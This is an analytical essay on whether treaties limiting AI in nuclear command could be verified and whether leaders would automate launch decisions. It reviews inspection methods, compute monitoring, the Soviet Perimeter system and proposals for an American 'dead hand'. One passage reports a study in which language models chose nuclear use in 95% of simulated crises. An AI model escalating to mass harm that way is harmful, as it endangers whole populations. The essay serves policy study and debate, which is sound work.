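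A one-way link is a less drastic form of separation. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so data can travel in only one direction. Inspectors can confirm this by examining both ends and trying to send a signal backwards. A one-way link from a warning computer into the launch equipment would be no safeguard, because it would carry data in the same direction as a launch command. A link pointing outwards would let headquarters monitor a missile without being able to command it. However, headquarters also could not use that link to lock the missile or call off a launch, which might make an unauthorised launch harder to stop.

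A mechanical two-person switch has two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both. Inspectors can see, test and photograph it. However, turning the keys may only send an input to a computer, which then sends the launch signal. Altered software could send the same signal with nobody in the room. The switch would be useful to inspectors only if the keys themselves completed the launch circuit.

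States might have to rebuild some of their launch equipment to meet that requirement. Mittelsteadt expects changes on this scale and does not consider them a reason to give up. For comparison, the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still destroying its stockpile when he wrote in 2021.

"Automated firebreak" could mean either a program that blocks certain commands or a physical gap. A well-tested program might protect the state that uses it as well as a physical gap would, but the gap gives a rival much better evidence.

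The Pentagon, however, plans to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services, with AI helping to make sense of the data. The plan, which Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications. Inspectors would have to trace each computer or network that nuclear and conventional forces share, and each may hold conventional military secrets that they would have to avoid seeing.

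Lin considers AI less risky when people can separate it from the rest of a system and keep working if it fails. He offers this as safety advice to states acting alone, but a state that followed it would also make its system easier to inspect.

### Checking hardware without reading secret code

Inspectors can check hardware for signs of AI without seeing classified code. Mittelsteadt's simplest method is to look for AI chips, which are designed to do many calculations in parallel. If the part that fires a weapon has no such chip and no connection to a part that has one, AI probably does not control the firing. He expects governments to find this less intrusive than a software inspection, because most of a chip's design secrets are invisible to the naked eye.

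Ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly. Mittelsteadt replies that a weapon too slow to be a real threat may not matter much. That is reasonable for a large drone that has to react in combat, but not for a launch system. A program that fires when radar indicates an attack and headquarters stops answering needs so little computation that a very old processor could run it, and it need not involve AI at all. Inspectors who found no AI chips would therefore learn almost nothing about whether a state had automated its launch system.

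Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz, who cite this example, see no equivalent for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate the inner workings of AI models into concepts that people understand, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

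This is a serious objection to any treaty under which inspectors must judge what a model does. It matters less for a launch-authorisation zone, where inspectors mainly have to check whether a circuit has a gap.

Mittelsteadt suggests cryptographic hashing for software that has to stay secret. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. In his example, the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. An inspector could keep the string for a launch program and compare it with a new one on the next visit to learn whether the program had changed, without learning how it worked.

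A hash of a program's code can show inspectors whether the program has changed, but not whether it complied in the first place. To establish that, someone has to read the code once, which is what the host wants to avoid. A computer rigged to deceive inspectors could also run new software and report the hash of the old version. Mittelsteadt imagines a separate device that would hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result. In a nuclear bunker, that would mean giving a foreign device a transmitter and access to a launch computer's memory, which the host seems very unlikely to allow.

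Another option is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but is hard to read. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that the best methods took about a day's effort to break. An attacker might also find weaknesses in the scrambled program without understanding all of it. Obfuscation is therefore far too weak to protect software that controls nuclear weapons.

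His last method uses Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic signals that running computers emit. A sensor would learn a system's normal patterns and alert inspectors to unfamiliar ones. DARPA-funded researchers found that a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. The method might suit a bunker better than a drone, since a bunker stays in one place and its equipment does the same few things every day. But a bypass would produce no unusual signal until someone used it, and by then the missile might already have been launched. The host would also have to leave the equipment unshielded near a rival's sensor, even though these signals can reveal what a computer does and sometimes the code it is running.

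### Monitoring large computing centres

Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements is about industrial-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for large-scale AI development and deployment. Its methods include rerunning part of a recorded job to check whether it matches what the operator declared, and using physical measurements of AI chips to account for the computing they have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing in a model's main training run as a stand-in for danger, partly because researchers do not understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. It also assumes that the governments involved strongly want an agreement to work.

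Daley describes a possible agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. The companies and agencies that run the computers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. This has a reasonable chance of working because a very large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of power and a cooling system.

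None of this applies to a small model in a command bunker. Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries must declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the most advanced models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each item of training data. A model with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion items, would then need

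6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about 17 million times below the threshold. One chip performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could finish the job in about 17 hours. A model of this size might well be able to sort radar signals or pick out vehicles in satellite images. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a vast amount of ordinary university and business computing.

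Electricity use would not reveal a model running in a military headquarters, because running a model takes much less computing than training it and needs only a few chips. Counting chips would not help much either, because an automated launch system has no minimum number of advanced chips. Nuclear inspectors can count uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs kilograms of one or the other.

A state could also use a large model in nuclear command without breaking the rules. A company could train the model for civilian customers, declare the run and pass every check, and the armed forces could then copy it. The monitors would have no reason to object to the training and might never hear about the copy. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities from extra computing at the time of use, with no new training run to declare.

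Inspectors who rerun a random sample of computing jobs can miss rare violations, which matters particularly for nuclear command. If they check *n* jobs and find none that break the rules, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of all jobs do. After 10,000 clean checks, that figure is 0.03%. This is reassuring if a violation takes a great deal of computing, as secretly training an advanced model would. But 0.03% of a million jobs is 300 jobs, and a recommendation to launch might take only one job.

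Monitoring might reveal more about AI used to find an enemy's nuclear forces, since searching large amounts of satellite or sonar data could require a big computing centre, and monitors might notice it growing. But they could not tell whether the centre was being used to find submarines or cargo ships without seeing the data, which would be among the state's most closely guarded intelligence.

Daley proposes addressing this kind of problem through "filterability", which means that monitors should be able to learn whether a state is complying without learning everything else, and the state should be able to check what information they took away. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He calls it "conjecture" whether this would work against a hostile government.

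### What nuclear inspections suggest about AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case for optimism. It reviews how states verified three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian limits on missiles and other forces, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. States made at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under these systems, and inspectors or monitors detected all of them.

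This record cannot include violations that nobody discovered, and, as Baker makes clear, it depends on looking at the strongest inspection systems. An earlier system for civilian nuclear programmes concentrated on sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting the country. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, adding more ways to investigate suspected secret sites.

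Launch-authorisation zones would have the same weakness as that early system, because inspectors would see only the switches and circuits that a state chose to show them. To find an undeclared launcher or a second command post, they would need intelligence from spies and satellites, as nuclear inspectors do. Satellites can help find silos and large launch vehicles, but they can't detect a cable between two rooms.

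Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that states have already managed. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. By his rough calculations, inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. To prepare, he thinks engineers need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments need to set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly if they later want to.

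Lin draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He cites Baker and Mittelsteadt in a footnote, but both are more hopeful than he is. Part of the disagreement is about what inspectors would be looking for. Baker is optimistic about inspecting thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, while Lin is writing about software in a nuclear command system, so both could be right.

Lin also says many commentators are drawn to agreements on AI modelled on nuclear arms control. His first example is *AI and Nuclear Decisions* (2025), in which Haleema Saadia, Tynchtykbek Israiilov, Ekaterina Mikhalevich and Jonas Sandbrink propose moving towards an arms control framework. He sees the appeal, since every state would gain from its rivals' restraint, but rejects such agreements as unverifiable. That objection is stronger against a framework that limits AI capabilities than against one that limits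 how a launch circuit is built.

Baker's most useful lesson for nuclear command may be that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Daley similarly describes how the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system.

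Two rivals could start with a mock-up of a launch console, or with equipment from a retired silo. One team of engineers would hide a bypass and the other would try to find it. Neither side would have to reveal working codes or live communication links. Repeated trials would let both sides measure how often inspectors missed a bypass, instead of guessing, and see what secrets the inspectors learned during the search. A good result would not prove that either side's real launch equipment matched the test equipment.

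### The methods compared

None of these papers rates the methods against all four things a treaty on AI in nuclear command could cover. The ratings below are rough and assume that inspectors can visit only the sites a state declares.

| Treaty object | Verification zones and physical separation | AI-chip checks, code hashes and emissions sensors | Monitoring of large computing centres |
|---|---|---|---|
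| Automated launch | Could check whether people must act before a weapon fires. Moderate confidence on the day of a visit, lower afterwards. High cost in secrecy, though less if inspectors see only a mechanical switch. | Could check whether launch software has changed. Low confidence that it complied in the first place. Very high cost. | Could check almost nothing, because the software may be tiny. |
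| AI decision support | Could check whether an advice system has a direct link to launch equipment, but not what advice it gives. Low confidence, because advice can come from any computer. High cost. | Could check whether a declared computer has AI chips or new software. Very low confidence. Very high cost. | Could check whether someone trained a very large model, but not whether a leader's staff use a copy. Very low confidence. Moderate cost. |
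| AI in early warning | Could check whether warning computers are cut off from launch equipment. Moderate confidence on the day of a visit. High cost. | Could check for AI chips and changes in software, but not whether warnings are reliable. Low confidence. Very high cost, since a rival might learn how to evade detection. | Could check very little, because useful models may be small. |
| AI that finds or attacks nuclear forces | Could check whether a person must approve a drone's strike, but not what the drone is searching for. Low confidence across a whole force. High cost. | Could check whether a particular drone carries AI chips. Low confidence about its purpose. High cost. | Could check whether computing capacity is growing. Low confidence about its purpose. Moderate cost, or very high if monitors see the data. |

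## Why leaders may keep launch decisions for themselves

Inspection matters less if no leader wants to build what a treaty would ban. Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the US think tank New America, makes this case in his June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. He begins with a study from King's College London in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer doesn't dispute the result, but he argues that no government is likely to let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because that will always be a political decision. He gives less weight to laws and diplomatic statements against letting a model decide, because governments can change or ignore them.

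Two former US officials reach a similar conclusion in the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control, recalls suggesting a promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions while he worked at the White House in mid-2021. Defense Department officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would use AI that way. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, adds that if nuclear use were only a matter of cold analysis, the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without any AI.

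Vaddi's point is probably the best evidence for the incentives case, since it concerns what a government did over decades rather than what its officials say they would do. McGuire explains the choice by arguing that removing the human would add a lot of risk for little benefit. Leaving the first decision to the president means a few very stressful minutes, and the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. But this evidence is about one rich country with a professional military and a large submarine force.

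Many specialists agree that humans should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan writes that launch decisions should remain "the sole domain of human leaders", and Lin makes the central role of humans the first of his five principles for using AI in nuclear forces. Singer goes beyond recommending this and predicts that leaders will keep these decisions for themselves whether or not anyone tells them to. He gives several reasons, some supported by much better evidence than others.

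### Confident leaders and distrustful voters

Singer argues that political leaders would keep launch decisions for themselves mainly because they have great confidence in their own judgement. He says an elected leader would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear launch. He offers no data on leaders' confidence, but the claim is plausible without it.

The comparison with a court nomination is weaker than it looks, though, because a president has weeks to choose a judge and has made many similar appointments. After a warning of incoming missiles, the president would have only minutes to decide and no similar experience to draw on, and even a confident person might then lean on a machine. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a crisis game in which players who feared losing contact with their forces often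 wanted to automate launch completely. A leader can also order a system in advance to retaliate if an attack destroys the capital, and might feel that they had made the decision themselves.

Singer also expects voters to punish any leader who proposed such a thing. He writes that only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". The number comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey that asked 1,397 US adults in March how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. "Almost all of the time" was the most trusting of the four answers, so Singer's "even" is misplaced. Another 18% chose "most of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". The question was also about AI information in general, and people who distrust a chatbot's medical advice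 may have no opinion about missile warning.

In the same survey, 51% of respondents opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it, a much narrower majority than the 3% figure suggests. The youngest adults opposed the idea by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%. Interviewers also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% wanted both. If people feel the same way about nuclear weapons, they would object to a machine that launches by itself but might well approve of one that advises the president.

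People who oppose automation in a survey also may not vote against a leader who adopts it. Voters can punish a leader only for what they hear about, and governments keep the details of nuclear command secret. A leader who wanted to automate would have no reason to announce it. In a democracy the secret might not last, because legislators would have to fund the work and any of the engineers could talk to a journalist. But voters can then deter a leader only if somebody is likely to find out about the system, and inspectors also have the problem of finding it.

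### Autocrats and their officers

Singer thinks authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. His example is China, where only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer calls this rule the "Chairman Responsibility System". He sees the same motive in China's wider military use of AI, where he thinks the leadership wants machines that follow orders so that it can steer operations from Beijing.

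This is a good reason to think that Xi Jinping would not let a machine overrule him, but a weaker reason to think he would not let one carry out orders he had given in advance. As Singer describes it, the rule determines who has the authority, and Xi could use that authority to give a computer standing instructions.

Leaders who want to guard their personal power may keep machines out of launch decisions, but the same motive can also favour automation, because the alternative to a machine is another person. An autocrat has to worry that officers will disobey an order, or act without one. McGuire makes this point about Russia, which he believes is the only country with an automated system for nuclear decisions. He attributes the system to Russian leaders' doubt that their people would use the weapons when told to, and to a military that is less professional than the American one. The United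 States is fairly sure that its crews would obey, so it gains much less from automating the chain of command.

### What 9,000 procurement requests can show

Singer's most impressive-sounding evidence about China is a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He writes that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once" in this "wish list".

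For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected the requests, which the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to invite bids from companies. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests related to AI, then used the model to translate them. They read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests about robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites for later papers.

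Singer may be right that the collection contains no nuclear projects, but that seems to be his own reading, because the study does not report it. Probasco and her colleagues do not discuss nuclear command, and they chose not to count requests by military task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. They also withheld references to individual requests, which are no longer online, so an outsider can't easily search the collection to check.

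Even confirming that the collection contains no requests for nuclear launch software would prove little, because it has no classified documents and no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the contracts were small, with deadlines of three to six months, and the PLA seems to have been looking for commercial firms it had not worked with before. A state is unlikely to buy software for launching nuclear missiles through contracts like these.

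As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China is working on AI for nuclear decisions, and that such a programme would have only a 2% chance of producing a public request. Finding no request should lower the analyst's estimate to 19.7%. It would be stronger evidence if the PLA were careless about secrecy, and Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly it asked for tools for cyber attacks and for tracking satellites. If a nuclear programme had a 30% chance of leaving a public trace, finding none would lower the estimate to about 15%, which is useful to know but not very reassuring.

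The requests are better evidence of what the PLA does want. In several, it sought systems that would gather news, social media and business data to predict political events and support strategic decisions. The PLA may value such tools partly because it does not trust its own officers' decision-making skills. Many other requests were for ways to detect submarines, including software that recognises them from underwater sound. So the documents that Singer cites as a sign of restraint over launch decisions also show strong demand for AI advice and for AI that could help find a rival's nuclear forces.

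Chinese specialists give a reason for this demand. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, an earlier study from CSET, the same Georgetown research centre, reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The officers, engineers and academics who wrote them saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the US military, although many worried that China was still behind.

### Machines that an enemy can fool

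Singer's technical reasons apply to democracies and dictatorships alike. An AI system that made nuclear decisions would have to be "adversarially robust", meaning that an enemy could not manipulate it by tampering with the data it receives. An enemy might fake signs of an attack to provoke a launch, or disguise a real attack so that the system did nothing. Engineers have long found such robustness very hard to achieve, and few systems would give an enemy a stronger motive to look for flaws.

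The other technical problem is that machine learning depends on past data, and there is none on fighting a nuclear war. Engineers could train a system on simulated wars instead, but it would learn its designers' guesses about how leaders behave.

Other researchers share these doubts. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, judged the algorithms of the time too unpredictable, brittle and vulnerable to cyber attack to run safety-critical systems unsupervised. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) reports significant concerns about whether large models are reliable enough to influence decisions about nuclear weapons. It also notes that nuclear-armed states already use older, rule-based AI in their command systems, and that today's deep-learning models pose larger and different problems.

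The technical objections are strongest for the judgements a president makes, such as what an enemy leader intends or whether a limited strike would end a war. They are weaker for simpler tasks such as recognising a missile launch, which software can learn from many missile tests and space launches. A system that retaliates after detecting nuclear explosions may need hardly any training data, although an enemy could still try to fool it. Human leaders have no experience of nuclear war either, so the lack of data counts against machines only if people are better at reasoning without precedents. People probably are better for now, because a leader can think about what another leader wants and can telephone to ask.

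These flaws deter leaders only if leaders know about them. Singer also warns that arms races are most dangerous in their early stages, when politicians and generals do not yet understand the new weapons and make bad decisions. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but they turned out to favour the defender. A leader who misjudged AI in the same way might trust a flawed system.

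### Fixed targets and fast machines

Singer's last reason is that nuclear forces have little use for AI's speed. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, while Iranian crews moved and hid their missiles and drones. AI helped both sides find moving targets and check whether they had hit them. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance.

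US priorities seem to fit this. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that "for the time being" AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. They note that work on some nuclear uses continues, including the cybersecurity of command systems.

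But US strategy includes threatening an enemy's nuclear forces, some of which move. Vaddi gives the example of a missile launcher in a forest. Intelligence on its position may be out of date, so the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. Quicker detection could let it use fewer, or send a conventional drone instead. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) treats adaptive targeting as a subsystem of nuclear command, alongside strategic warning and decision support. Vaddi also thinks the United States will look for ways to get more out of the weapons it has, because it wants to deter two major rivals at once and can't afford to double its arsenal.

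Singer's point is also about carrying out a planned attack. A government that thinks it is under attack must instead learn what is happening before its time runs out. Singer expects that new missiles, which can manoeuvre around sensors, will shorten that time. This would make fast software more attractive for warning and advice, even if the targets never move.

### Which reasons survive better AI

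Singer believes militaries are leaving AI out of nuclear decisions, and he supports this with a quotation, credited to "a study", that command systems have "synthesized automation but not autonomy" for decades. The wording matches a sentence in Johnson's 2022 essay almost exactly, but Johnson is less reassuring than the quotation implies. A few lines later, Johnson describes a broad consensus against giving launch decisions to AI, but he calls it fragile and is unsure whether it can withstand the temptation to move first. He thinks the important questions are which states will bring AI into their nuclear forces, when, and how far.

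The technical reasons are the most likely to weaken. As machines become more reliable, it gets harder to argue that they would do worse than a frightened, sleep-deprived human. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, makes this point to Vaddi by comparing AI with self-driving taxis, which he already prefers to an average human driver. Vaddi accepts that in five or ten years machines will probably do much intelligence and targeting work better than people. But he thinks the launch decision will stay with the president, because it depends on domestic and international politics as well as military analysis. AI's resistance to an enemy's tricks may improve more slowly than its general ability, since the enemy's tools improve too.

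Public distrust has changed little so far. Quinnipiac's figures on trust were about the same as a year earlier, although the share of people using AI to research topics had risen from 37% to 51%. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of US adults in July and August, 49% had little or no confidence that information from AI chatbots or search results was reliable. Confidence had risen somewhat since 2024, while daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11%. Even as use grew, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year. Voters may therefore stay hostile to automated launch long after the technical case against it has weakened.

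A leader's attachment to personal power does not depend on how well AI works, so it could persist however much AI improves. But a ruler who fears his own officers will find AI a more attractive replacement for them as it becomes more reliable.

### When a ban would enforce itself

A small model shows how strong these reasons would have to be. Suppose a state has agreed not to automate its launch decision. Let R be the value to the state of complying, T the value of automating without detection, and D the value of automating and getting caught. If monitoring catches a violation with probability p, the average value of cheating is

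pD + (1 − p)T

The state complies if R is at least this large. As long as getting caught is worse than getting away with it, so that T is greater than D, this rearranges to

p ≥ (T − R) / (T − D)

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. With R = 10, T = 14 and D = 2, the detection probability must be at least 4/12, or one third. If T is 9, the right-hand side is negative, so the state complies even without monitoring. The ban is self-enforcing whenever T is no greater than R. Singer is in effect claiming that T is below R for every leader with nuclear weapons and will remain so.

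Splitting T into parts shows what could change that. Suppose automation adds 4 to the 10 a leader gets from complying, because it makes retaliation more certain. It also subtracts 3 for expected harm from errors and enemy manipulation, and 2 for the leader's loss of personal control. T is then 10 + 4 − 3 − 2 = 9, which is less than R, so the ban is self-enforcing. If better AI reduced the expected harm from 3 to 2, T would equal R, and after any further improvement the ban would need some monitoring. With no errors or manipulation, T would be 12 and monitoring would have to catch at least 20% of violations.

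If leaders valued personal control at 4 or more, the ban would be self-enforcing even with a perfect machine. The long-run version of Singer's argument therefore depends on whether leaders value control more than the military gain from automation. Nobody has measured either value, and both surely differ between leaders.

Voter anger affects only D, because voters can't react to a violation unless it is detected. Their anger makes detection more effective, but detection is still needed. If public anger lowers D from 2 to −6 in the case where T is 14, the required detection probability falls from 33% to 20%. A dictator with less to fear from exposure might have a D of 8, and monitoring would then have to catch 67% of violations.

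The model treats the state and its leader as one, although a leader may care more about keeping office than about the country's safety. It also assumes that leaders judge options by their average outcome, which is doubtful when one possible outcome is nuclear war.

### What the wish for control does not cover

A leader who insists on making the final decision may still want as much AI advice as possible, since a confident leader can take advice and still feel in charge. Singer thinks it extremely unlikely that a leader weighing a nuclear strike would even consult an AI. This is the least convincing part of his essay. A reader who agreed with most of it imagined the best political and military adviser ever, always present and able to answer almost instantly, and asked whether a leader deciding on a launch would really not consult it, even as one adviser among many. Former officials who share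 Singer's view of the launch decision expect AI to help with much of what leads up to it. McGuire calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command "profoundly wrong", because he expects large benefits for early warning and detection. Vaddi can imagine AI recommending options to a president.

AI that finds submarines or mobile missiles also leaves every decision with the leader. Vaddi says the United States wants other countries to have secure retaliatory forces in calmer times, but would want to be able to find and attack those forces in a nuclear war. He therefore expects it to keep developing this ability.

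Leaders' incentive to keep the launch decision for themselves applies mainly to the first use of nuclear weapons. McGuire insists that a human must make that choice, but thinks that once nuclear weapons are flying "all bets are off", and that AI would probably make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear strikes. Vaddi raises a less extreme possibility, in which a president might approve a single option for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region would then choose when and how to hit each target. No US nuclear weapon works this way today, but he thinks people may see advantages in it in a few decades. In that scenario, the president would keep the decision that Singer says leaders will never give up, but machines would make many of the later ones.

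A government also has to believe that its rival's leader wants to keep control. Suppose, in the same illustration, that a government is 90% sure that its rival's T is 9 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 14. Monitoring that would catch a quarter of violations would not change the rival's choice. A leader with a T of 9 would comply without monitoring, and one with a T of 14 would cheat despite it, because deterring that leader takes a detection probability of one third. The government therefore still faces a 10% chance that its rival has automated. Incentives make a violation less likely, but deterring a leader who is tempted takes the same probability of detection as before.

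Suspicion can also weaken this incentive. Singer describes leaders who see AI in all-or-nothing terms and equate falling behind with losing all control over events. Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind may push a state to add more automation and AI to its nuclear forces. In the model, complying is worth more to a leader who believes the other side is complying too. If doubt about the rival cuts R from 10 to 7 while T stays at 9, a ban that needed no monitoring now needs enough to catch at least 2/7 of violations, or about 29%. Two leaders who would both rather keep the decision for themselves could each automate because neither trusted the other to hold back.

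## When a leader may gain from automated launch

Two kinds of leader might value automated launch, although Singer's argument assumes that automation has little to offer a leader. One fears that an enemy will kill the leadership before anyone can order retaliation, and so needs a machine that fires after a nuclear attack. The other wants to frighten an enemy into backing down, and so needs a machine that lets him or her threaten a launch over something much smaller, such as an air strike on invading troops.

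### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always fire on a valid order and never fire without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never dilemma". A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer from using it. But if an enemy kills everyone who knows the code, the lock also prevents retaliation. A government can give officers the code in advance, but then it has to trust them not to use it early.

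Even a state with well-hidden submarines has to worry about "decapitation", an attack on its leadership, because the crews may never receive an order to launch. Its leaders can prepare by arranging for subordinates or a machine to act in their place if they die.

The value of such an arrangement depends on how likely retaliation already is. Suppose an attacker would gain 70 from a first strike and lose 100 if the victim retaliated, so that attacking is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below 70%. A state whose leaders have a 60% chance of getting an order out is in danger, and delegation that raised the figure to 90% would make it safe from this attacker. A state that starts at 90% is already safe and doesn't need to take the risk of delegating.

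Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. He expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more they trust their second-strike forces, and he suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation relatively tempting. He calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

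The risk of an accidental launch also depends on how long the automated system is on. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing by mistake each day, that risk would be about 0.1% over a ten-day crisis and about 3.6% over a year. Leaders would have good reason to leave such a system off until a crisis.

### Perimeter and the officer in the bunker

The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee retaliation, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked once someone had activated it:

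1. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too.
4. It then passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

In most accounts, according to Horowitz, Perimeter would also fire rockets that carried the launch order to commanders in the field.

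Reader Supported News leaves out the officer and describes a system that would launch all the remaining Soviet missiles by itself after losing contact with the Kremlin and detecting flashes and radioactivity over Moscow. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

If the officer could refuse to launch, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but not the launch, and a treaty requiring a human decision before any launch would allow Perimeter. But he would have had little information on which to base that decision. He would have known that a nuclear weapon had exploded and that Moscow was not responding, and both facts would have come from the system that had given him authority to launch.

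Perimeter may still exist. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". These statements are some evidence, but a government that wanted to deter an attack on its leaders would have reason to make them even if they were false.

A system like this could also make nuclear war less likely. Leaders who expect retaliation even if they are killed have less need to launch on warning, so they can wait to find out whether an attack is real. This is probably the best argument for automating retaliation, but it holds only if the system waits for actual explosions and stays off in normal times.

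### What US presidents delegated

American presidents faced the same problem and delegated nuclear launch authority to other people. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note that presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan did this in various circumstances. The president's "sole authority" therefore coexisted for decades with arrangements that allowed someone else to launch.

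This history qualifies Singer's claim that leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives, because several presidents were willing to let others make it under some conditions. But they chose military commanders rather than machines, which supports Vaddi's point that the United States could have automated its war plan long ago and did not.

A commander with advance authority might launch without good reason. But a commander can also wait for more information, notice that something makes no sense, or refuse, whereas a machine with no human in its chain cannot disobey. The possibility of refusal makes it harder to convince an enemy that retaliation is certain, but it can prevent a launch when the warning is false.

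The United States once relied on a simple machine in a narrow case. Early B-52 bombers carried a system that would detonate their nuclear bombs if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude, according to War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The system would only have completed an attack that people had already ordered.

### An American dead hand

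Two US deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed going much further in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles can fly low on winding routes that are hard to track by radar.

They considered three alternatives that did not involve AI. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it retaliated. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place its own fast missiles near its rivals, hoping that shared danger would lead to negotiations.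 They believed this had happened before the INF Treaty, but the approach would fail if even one nuclear power refused to take part.

Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. The system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces to carry one out. They said this would be far more than a dead man's switch, since the machine would act on its own assessment of the threat. They warned that AI was "no panacea" and said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever solution the country chose.

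Five years later they described the idea in more detail in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the new president would review a set of attack scenarios with advisers and pick a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

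To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would assess the same data, and a human would have to intervene if they disagreed. This protects against false alarms only to the extent that the algorithms make different mistakes. Three algorithms that each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 cases would all do so together once in a billion cases if their errors were independent, but close to once in 1,000 if the same unusual signals triggered all three.

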